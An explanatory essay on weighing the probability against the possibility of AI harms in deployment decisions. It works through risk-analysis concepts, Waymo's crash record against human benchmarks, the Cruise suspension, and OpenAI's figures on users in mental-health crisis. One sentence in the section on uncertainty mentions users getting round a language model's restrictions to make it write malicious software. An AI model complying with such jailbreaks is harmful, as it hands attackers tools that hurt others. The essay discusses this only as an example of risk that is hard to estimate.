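# Weighing the probability of AI harms against their possibility in deployment decisions

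## What it means to say a harm is possible, likely or acceptable

Deploying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means putting it into use, as when a company opens a chatbot to the public, a city allows driverless taxis on its streets, or a hospital runs a diagnostic program on its patients' scans. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the system is safe enough, and the harms at issue have usually not happened yet. Almost any useful system could contribute to a serious harm, so opponents of deployment can nearly always describe one, and supporters can nearly always reply that it is improbable. Much of the vocabulary for settling these disputes comes from risk analysis, a discipline that developed to deal with familiar dangers such as explosives, toxic chemicals and nuclear accidents.

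A health service might consider offering patients a chatbot to answer questions about their medicines. The chatbot could state a wrong dose, and a patient who followed the advice could die. "The chatbot could kill a patient" is a possibility claim, a statement that a harm could happen, with no indication of how likely it is. A probability estimate is a number or range for how likely a defined harm is over a stated period or amount of use, such as "between one and five deaths for every ten million conversations".

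### Possible, plausible, probable

The word "could" covers claims of very different strength. The weakest is logical possibility, which requires only that the description contain no contradiction. It is logically possible, for example, that the chatbot will persuade every diabetic in the country to stop taking insulin on the same day. A stronger claim is that the harm has a plausible causal path, a sequence of steps that known mechanisms can each bring about. For example, the chatbot tells a patient to take a weekly drug every day, the patient trusts the chatbot over the label, and no pharmacist or relative notices in time. This sequence is believable, but describing it does not establish how probable it is.

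We can estimate a harm's probability by estimating how often each step leading to it follows the one before. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chatbot makes this error in one conversation in 10,000, that one patient in 20 acts on it, and that one in ten of those patients dies. Multiplying these figures gives one death in two million conversations. Each added step lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged, so a detailed, vivid scenario is often less probable than a vague one, even if it sounds more convincing.

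In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a pattern in debates about nanotechnology that he calls the "mere possibility argument": A can lead to B, B should not happen, therefore A should not happen. Enthusiasts argue the same way from possible benefits. Critics spoke of implants that control behaviour, promoters spoke of devices that clear blocked arteries, and each side noticed the uncertainty in the other's predictions more readily than in its own.

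Anyone can make an unlimited number of such arguments. Almost any action could set off a social conflict that ends in a war, and so could almost any omission. A consideration that applies equally to every option can't help in choosing between them. Hansson therefore proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is whether an opposite effect is at least as plausible and at least as important. For example, the chatbot might state a fatal dose, but it might also warn a patient about a fatal combination of drugs that a hurried doctor missed. The test of alternative causes is whether the harm is just as plausible without the technology. Hansson's example is the "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Any useful invention could produce a similar divide. Patients can likewise learn a wrong dose from a web page or a misheard phone call.

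The mere possibility of harm is sometimes enough to rule out an action. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. If someone warns him that it might be loaded, he should put it down, even though nobody has any reason to think it is. The case is easy because pulling the trigger would achieve nothing of value. Hansson also considers research on devices that carry drugs to a target organ. There, the possibility of a long-delayed toxic effect has to be weighed against the possibility of better treatment, so the argument from mere possibility is much weaker.

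Deployment decisions mostly resemble the case of the drug carriers, since refusal has consequences of its own. A patient who cannot reach the chatbot at midnight may guess instead. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, give the standard illustration of people who are afraid of flying, drive instead, and so take on more risk. Harms are possible whether or not the health service deploys the chatbot, so possibility alone cannot settle whether it should. For cases without usable probabilities, Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, suggests considering, among other things, how novel the danger is, whether it has limits in space and time, whether it interferes with complex systems, and whether the choice will look defensible in retrospect. Where evidence on likelihood exists, it is a more direct guide.

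### Two opposite errors

People who do have evidence on likelihood often use it poorly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that when a harm arouses strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and neglect its probability. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. The median answer for a $20 penalty was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

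That result calls for some caution, because a companion experiment from the same paper did not show the same effect when it was repeated. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, had participants choose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. In the original experiment, with 40 participants, 70% preferred the kiss when they had a 1% chance of getting their choice and 35% when they were certain to get it. Among 7,218 participants in the repetition, the figures were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The project did not repeat the shock experiment itself.

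Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk rose tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the average payment rose by 173% for students who read a plain description and by 81% for students who read a gruesome one. This difference fits his theory but was not statistically significant. The significant result was that, across all the students, a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled the payment, from about $104 to $221. Other surveys Sunstein cites show similar insensitivity. In one, people offered the same average insurance premium against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, support the role of emotion. They found that people attend less to probabilities when the outcomes are things like medical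 side effects than when they are sums of money. Still, the evidence for a general insensitivity to small probabilities is stronger than the evidence for a special role of fear, although most of the evidence for general insensitivity comes from hypothetical questions, where nobody had to pay.

The same insensitivity can make people dismiss a risk. Sunstein describes insurance experiments in which people treated risks below some level as zero but paid far more than the expected cost to insure against risks above it. In another study, 90% of people who learned that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip said they would not wear a seat belt.

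In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, warns against dismissing potential disasters too easily. He criticizes a *Nature* editorial that called talk of human extinction through AI fearmongering and a distraction from present harms. He argues that the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and concludes that the burden of proof is uneven. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss few heart attacks, while a criminal court accepts some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. When a missed warning could lead to billions of deaths, the heavier burden falls on those who want to dismiss it.

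Price's historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals had warned the day before that the cold made a launch too dangerous, but managers overruled them. NASA's management put its target for catastrophic failure at one in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry estimated the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that threatens the species.

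Critics can object that a large enough imagined disaster would then rule out almost anything, a puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price grants the point in general but answers that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer, but it makes his case depend on experts' estimates as well as the size of the disaster, so the case is only as good as those estimates. His comparison with aviation is also incomplete, because the aviation figure counts accidents per flight and he does not say whether the matching unit for AI would be a model, a year, or the whole development of the technology. Finally, his principle is about when to ignore a risk, and a danger can deserve study and safeguards even if its probability is far too low to justify refusing deployment.

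### What a risk estimate has to specify

Most technical writing, like the European Union's AI Act, treats risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) give the example of a huge but very unlikely volcanic eruption, which may pose less risk than a moderate one that is much more likely. They divide risk into the hazard (the source of harm), the exposure (the people and property it could reach) and their vulnerability. A system that recommends videos is a mild hazard to any one viewer, but it reaches nearly everyone on a large platform, so the total risk can be considerable. For a deployed system, the most convenient measure of exposure is the amount of use over which harm is counted, such as miles, conversations, users or years. A probability such as "a 1% risk of death" has no definite meaning unless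 the exposure is stated.

A base rate is how often an event occurs in a relevant population, before anyone considers the details of a particular case. For the medicines chatbot, it might be how often patients on a given drug take a dangerous dose in a year. A baseline is the alternative against which one compares the system's risk. Absolute risk is the total risk of the harm with the system deployed, and marginal risk is what the deployment adds to the baseline risk.

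Suppose the chatbot leads to three deaths per ten million questions, while leaflets and a telephone line lead to two. The absolute risk is three and the marginal risk is one. But if patients who are refused the chatbot would instead ask a less careful general-purpose program that leads to five deaths per ten million, the marginal risk is minus two, and the deployment saves lives. Only the baseline differs between the two calculations, and much of the argument over AI deployment is about which baseline is right.

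### Chance, ignorance and two readings of probability

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which an event occurs over a long run of similar trials. For example, a fair die shows a six in about one-sixth of throws. On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability is how confident someone is, or ought to be, given the available evidence. It can be expressed as the odds at which that person would take either side of a bet. People can have degrees of belief about events that will happen once or never, but two careful people may disagree about how likely the same event is.

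The frequency reading needs a record of trials, and a short record supports only weak conclusions. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can rule out only failure rates above about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand test conversations without a failure therefore rule out only rates above roughly one in 330, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million conversations. The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th mission. If the engineers' estimate of a one in 100 chance of disaster per launch was right, 24 launches without disaster still had a 79% chance of happening. That record was almost as compatible with the engineers' estimate as with the managers' estimate of one in 100,000. Trials also have to resemble the case in question, and developers keep changing their systems, so last year's conversations may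 be evidence about a different model.

Uncertainty can come from chance or from ignorance. The outcome of throwing a fair die is uncertain, but the probabilities are known exactly. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024), Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati contrast the die with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can adapt to many tasks, including some the designers never had in mind. It was easy to foresee that someone would get round a language model's restrictions and have it write malicious software, but they argue that it is much less clear how anyone could have assigned a probability to this before large-scale release. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Research and experience can reduce it, whereas throwing a die more times does not make the next throw more predictable. Formal methods such as belief and plausibility measures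 can record how much of an estimate is ignorance, but the most common way is to give a range.

A stated probability does not make the ignorance go away. Hansson pointed out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that a figure for the effects of low-dose radiation settles the matter only for someone who is certain that the experts have it right, and experts have been wrong before. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, took up the same difficulty for very small probabilities with very high stakes. Any such figure depends on an argument (a theory, a model and a calculation) and the argument may contain a mistake. The rule for combining the two cases is

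P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The chance that the analysis is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. When an estimated risk is far below the rate at which the analysts make mistakes, nearly all the remaining risk may come from those mistakes.

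### When a risk is worth running

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what one gets for taking it. The simplest rule compares expected values. Let B be the yearly benefit of a deployment over the alternative, L the loss if the harm occurs, and p the probability that the deployment brings about the harm in a given year. The expected loss is p × L, and the benefit exceeds it as long as p is smaller than the break-even probability

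p* = B / L.

A system that brings in 10 million a year and could cause a loss of 5 billion has a break-even probability of 0.2% a year (10 million divided by 5 billion). Decision-makers then only need to judge whether the disaster is more or less likely than that, and a rough estimate may be enough. If experts' estimates run from 0.001% to 0.05%, they differ by a factor of 50 but all lead to the same decision, because all are below 0.2%. If the estimates run from 0.05% to 1%, the decision depends on which are right, and it is worth paying for better evidence.

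This formula accounts for both Hansson's and Price's points. Hansson's visitor gains next to nothing by pulling the trigger, so B and p* are close to zero, and even the faintest possibility of a bullet is reason enough not to pull it. Price's principle follows because p* falls in proportion as L grows. Raising the loss in the example from 5 billion to 500 billion lowers the break-even probability to 0.002% a year. Pascal's mugging also arises from L. However small a probability one assigns to a disaster, someone can name a finite loss so large that p* falls below that probability. The formula then rules out deployment unless one also lowers the probability as the claimed loss grows.

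The formula uses marginal risk, which is the risk that deployment adds. Suppose the loss has a 0.3% chance of occurring each year with the system deployed and a 0.15% chance without it. The absolute risk is above the 0.2% threshold, but the deployment passes because it adds only 0.15 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that lowers the yearly probability of a 5 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points is worth 5 million a year.

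There are good reasons not to decide by the ratio alone. It requires measuring benefit and loss in the same unit, which is hard when the benefit is revenue and the loss is deaths. It also doesn't account for who benefits and who bears the loss. And it treats one catastrophe of 5 billion as no worse than 5,000 accidents of a million each, although a society can recover from the accidents but may not recover from the catastrophe. For such reasons, many institutions instead set a risk threshold, a level of probability and severity above which they treat a risk as unacceptable. Some follow versions of the precautionary principle, which permits action against a serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is.

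### Small probabilities over many uses

A probability per use says little until one knows the number of uses. If each use has probability p of causing the harm, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that every single use passes without harm. The expected number of events is n × p. Take a harm with a probability of one in a million per conversation, and a chatbot that holds ten million conversations. The chance of at least one event is about 99.995%, and one should expect about ten. "Each conversation is extremely safe" and "this system will almost certainly hurt someone" are then both true.

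This is why an individual and a regulator can reasonably react differently to the same figure. Sunstein notes that a person may do well to ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but a government should not ignore it when all 200 million of its citizens face it, because the expected toll is 400. The seat-belt answers overlooked how risk also accumulates over repeated trips. Someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years takes about 40,000 trips, so a risk of 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million, becomes a lifetime risk of 1%. A yearly probability of 0.2% likewise grows to about 9.5% over 50 years.

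Wider use does not by itself make a deployment less worthwhile. If benefit and harm grow in proportion, the balance between them is the same for ten million conversations as for one. The balance worsens when the benefit levels off while the harm keeps growing, or when a single event is so bad that later benefits cannot offset it.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. Human pharmacists make different mistakes on different days, but every copy of a chatbot runs on the same model, so a flaw introduced in one update can reach all its users at once. The expected number of events may still be ten, but they can come in a cluster after a long period in which the system appears safe. Zanotti and colleagues recommend first introducing new AI systems to a limited number of users and monitoring the results, but warn that some risks appear only at the scale of a whole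 society. Even ordinary errors can be too rare for a small trial to reveal. A trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, though the same harm is nearly certain to appear once the system is in general use.

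## Driverless cars and the human crash rate

Police forces and road agencies have recorded human drivers' crashes and mileage for decades, so researchers can compare the harm driverless cars cause with the harm human drivers cause over the same distance. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Nobody could have known the service's crash rate when it began. By mid-2026, its cars had driven far enough to give a reliable rate for most kinds of crash, though not for deaths.

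### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. They began with the simplest case, a fleet that never has a fatal crash. With a probability p of a death per mile, the chance of n miles without one is again (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the record must be so long that a fleet with that rate would have only a 5% chance of producing it:

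(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n, or n ≈ 3/p.

Under the statistical rule of three, dividing 3 by the human death rate gives the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no worse. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so that distance is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the fleet could drive in two months.

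This test is hard to pass. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would fail about 78% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore considered fleets that do have fatal crashes. If driverless cars had a death rate 20% below the human one, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence. Their fleet of 100 cars would need 518 years to drive that far. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, and recommended simulations, pilot studies and regulations that could change as evidence came in.

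The arithmetic still holds, but two assumptions behind these long waits no longer fit. Waymo has about 3,000 cars, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), and they drive over four million miles a week. Large improvements are also much easier to detect than small ones. If driverless cars cut the death rate by 80%, about 580 million miles would usually show that they beat the 2013 human rate. Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027 at its present pace.

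The calculation also assumes that the car and how people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a mailing-list exchange quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Waymo keeps changing its software and adding new streets, and its published totals combine all versions. Most of the miles are recent, which helps, but the average could still hide one bad release.

### What Waymo's record supports

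Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives its rates, the approximate numbers of crashes they imply, and 95% confidence intervals calculated from those numbers.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes / expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
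|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 / 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 / 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 / 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact. This is reasonable for random error, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, but it ignores any mistake in how the benchmark was built. There are plenty of injury and airbag crashes to count, but only three serious-injury crashes. The gap between three and 58 is still far too large to be luck. The exact percentage is less certain, because if Waymo had missed three other serious crashes, the reduction would be 90%.

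Results for single cities need more care, because the same "100% reduction" can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in either Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so zero is strong evidence of a reduction. In Atlanta, they would have had 1.2, according to company figures quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), so an average driver would have a 30% chance of driving the same miles without a serious-injury crash.

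The latest peer-reviewed study of Waymo's overall record, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers fewer miles than the newer figures but agrees with them. It examined 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and found statistically significant reductions in crashes at all three levels of severity. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo puts the drop in injury crashes at 96%, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The cars are less successful at avoiding being hit from behind, which depends largely on other drivers. In the figures through June 2026, front-to-rear crashes with injuries were 48% below the benchmark.

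The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found 64 crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. That rate was 68% below the human one (interval 60% to 75%), and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%). The sample was too small to answer some questions. Based on three crashes with cyclists, Waymo's rate was 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, which is compatible with either a large improvement or a serious problem. Waymo's newer figures, with nine cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected, suggest an improvement.

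Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion, as Waymo acknowledges. At its current pace, the company would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in early July 2026, but one of its cars had already been involved in a fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off, according to a Tucson news article, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human statistics also include crashes in which a driver was blameless. With one death instead of none, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which for 271 million miles is 1.7 deaths per 100 million, well above the human figure of 1.09.

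Even that comparison depends on the benchmark. The figure of 1.09 counts deaths on all American roads. On the city streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle in a crash separately. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes by now, so one or two would be encouraging but not conclusive.

### How to count human crashes

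A benchmark can mislead if it uses the wrong unit. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles driven. A company counts one crash each time one of its cars collides with something, so the second rate is the right comparison. Under the first, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would appear to crash about 78% more often.

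Minor crashes are hard to compare because driverless-car companies and human drivers report them differently. Until June 2025, federal rules required the companies to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report even serious crashes to the police. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. Waymo adds the missing injury crashes to its human benchmark. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on those measures.

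Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the driverless data. They read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors that ordinary cars lack. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified, even with doubtful cases included. This method avoids guessing how many crashes human drivers don't report, but it relies on the researchers' judgement and on descriptions that companies had partly blacked out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types rather than overall rates, and applies stricter and looser definitions of a reportable crash to both human-driven and driverless cars.

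The choice of roads can affect the size of Waymo's lead more than either correction. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and adds unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including quieter streets, and didn't add unreported crashes. The studies also cover different years. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below the lower one.

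Both studies exclude motorways from the human figures, but neither can adjust fully for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage in enough detail. The results also provide little evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities. The human benchmark also changes over time. Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes in San Francisco fell from 0.44 per million miles in the March 2026 edition to 0.39 in the June edition. The national death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars improved.

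Newer cars are therefore a fairer comparison for some purposes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers in general and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent models with modern safety equipment, so older equipment on human-driven cars explains little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it is only partly independent.

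A more basic objection is that the average driver is a low bar, as Streetsblog USA argues in its headline, *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. Waymo uses simulations to compare its system with an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but no one can calculate that driver's crash rate, because no one knows how many miles people drive in that state. To match Waymo's injury rate, a careful driver would have to avoid 82% of the average driver's injury crashes, including those that other people cause. Some drivers may manage this, but alcohol and distraction alone seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

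Both baselines are legitimate, but they suit different cases. If a driverless taxi replaces ordinary traffic, comparing it with the average driver shows how many injuries it prevents. If it replaces a sober professional driving at noon, that comparison overstates the benefit. A city might also reasonably require a company to fix an avoidable fault even when its cars are already safer than both baselines.

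Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, which further complicates the comparison because fewer people could get hurt. This is a real benefit when the car replaces a trip with a driver, but extra empty trips add traffic. At 18% of the human injury rate, driverless cars would have to drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to be in as many injury crashes as before. Empty cars cannot explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments, since the airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

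The companies themselves supply most of the evidence. Federal rules require them to report crashes, but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but most of its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those competitors' crash rates. Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo's mileage. The researchers had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents before they could start reading them, and they call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

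### Single failures against a better average

In October 2023, California's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after a single crash. Earlier that month, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her along the road. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. After the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless service everywhere.

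It is unclear whether Cruise's driverless cars were safer overall than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of these cars that people would probably have reported to the police, two of which involved serious injuries. Waymo's 64 crashes, over 50 million miles, also included two with serious injuries. Without a comparable mileage figure for Cruise, nobody could show that its ordinary driving prevented enough injuries to make up for the new kind of failure.

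Waymo has also had failures, though none has forced it to close its whole service. In May 2025 it recalled the software of about 1,200 cars after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation that October into how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses, and the company issued another recall in December. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica. The car had been travelling at about 17 miles per hour, and Waymo said it braked to about six before impact. The child had minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, opened an inquiry. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its motorway service because of problems around construction zones.

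There are good arguments for giving a new kind of failure extra weight. When a human driver misjudges a school bus, we learn little about other drivers, but all of Waymo's cars run closely related software, so they may share the same fault. The overall crash rate also reflects the places where the cars have driven so far, and a fault that has rarely mattered could cause more failures when the company expands to more school routes or motorways. And the people harmed by the new failure, such as a pedestrian dragged along the road by a car, may not be the ones who benefit from the lower average crash rate.

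On the other side, the overall rate already includes injuries from new kinds of failure, so counting them again exaggerates the danger. A leg broken in an ordinary collision is just as bad as one broken because of a software fault. If a city closes a safer service, many of its passengers will travel in cars with human drivers instead. In a statement reprinted in Colorado DOT's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, objected that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, because a correction can reach every car.

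A break-even calculation helps decide between these positions. Waymo has had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected in 271 million miles, or one fewer for about every five million miles. At its present mileage, a new fault would have to cause an extra serious crash roughly every eight days to cancel this benefit. One crash in which a child has minor injuries is far below that rate, so it cannot by itself justify closing the service. It can still justify an investigation, because the fault may be more common than one crash suggests. The same question of how far one incident should change an estimate arises with the agent break-ins of 2026.

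A narrow restriction often makes more sense than a general ban. When Waymo withdrew from motorways, it stopped the trips on which the construction-zone problem could cause harm and kept operating on ordinary streets, where its record is strongest. The stronger reason for suspending Cruise was doubt about the company's honesty. Regulators rely on companies' own reports to determine the overall crash rate, so a company that misleads them about one crash also weakens the evidence about all the others.

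### Why the odds are countable

This calculation is possible partly because crashes, at least nonfatal ones, happen often enough to count. If Waymo's cars crashed at the human rate, they would have had about a thousand injury crashes by now, enough to measure even a modest improvement.

Exposure can also be measured, because miles are much the same measure for a person and a machine, and this makes incident counts far more useful. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported driverless-car incidents with the distance these cars drove in California. The monthly number of incidents rose slightly while the rate per mile fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The paper's average of 1.67 incidents per million miles looks close to the human crash rate, but the incidents came from several states and included near misses, while the miles came only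 from California.

Human driving is a familiar baseline for judging the risk of driverless cars. Society already tolerates human driving and records the harm it causes, and people would drive more if driverless taxis disappeared. But the closest alternative to a new language model may be another AI model whose risks nobody has measured.

Even for driverless cars, good evidence came only after deployment. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, and an average driver would have had only about a 13% chance of an injury crash over that distance. By 2024 it was driving 20.9 million miles a year there. Officials who let the first cars onto the streets had to rely on simulations, supervised tests and the company's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). Starting with a small fleet limited the harm the cars could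 do if that argument was wrong.

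## Chatbots and users in mental-health crisis

Companies that run chatbots can count conversations as easily as Waymo counts miles, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the harm. A car crash usually leaves damage and a report. When someone's mental illness worsens after weeks of talking to a chatbot, it is often unclear whether the conversations contributed, and many such cases never reach anyone who could record them. The best-known figures therefore describe how many users appear to be in crisis, and people often misread them as measures of the harm chatbots cause.

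### What OpenAI counted

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They cover possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality, for example through delusions) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy), explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The head counts in the table are based on Platformer's report at the time that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week.

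| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Multiplying a weekly count by 52 would also overstate the yearly number, because many of the same people will be in crisis from one week to the next.

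In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported a newer total of over 900 million weekly users but no new percentages. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied that total by the old 0.15% to get 1.35 million people a week. This assumes the share has stayed the same, although OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

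### How many crises to expect anyway

A group of 800 million people will include many in crisis, whatever software they use. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and about 1.4% had made a plan. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% covers a single week, so it isn't directly comparable to these annual figures. If each person who made a plan was in crisis for only one week, about 0.03% of adults would be in crisis in an average week. If each crisis lasted all year, 1.4% would be. The survey would match OpenAI's figure if the average crisis lasted five or six weeks and everyone in crisis told ChatGPT. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's users live all over the world and its definition includes intent without a plan. Still, the 0.15% is not evidence that ChatGPT users are in crisis more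 often than other people.

Age also affects the comparison. In the same survey, about 12% of people aged 18 to 25 had seriously considered suicide in the past year, which implies a rate of about 4% among older adults. If half of a chatbot's adult users were under 26, we should expect about 8% of its adult users to have seriously considered suicide in the past year, even if the chatbot had no effect. OpenAI did not break down its estimates by age, so nobody outside the company can properly adjust for it.

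The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. At that rate, a group of 800 million would include 2.7 million people with schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's count for psychosis and mania together. Many of them will have their symptoms under control with treatment, or will never mention them to a chatbot.

The world suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week. Some of them would have talked to ChatGPT in their last days even if it had no effect on them. But if ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by just 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, a change too small to stand out in national statistics.

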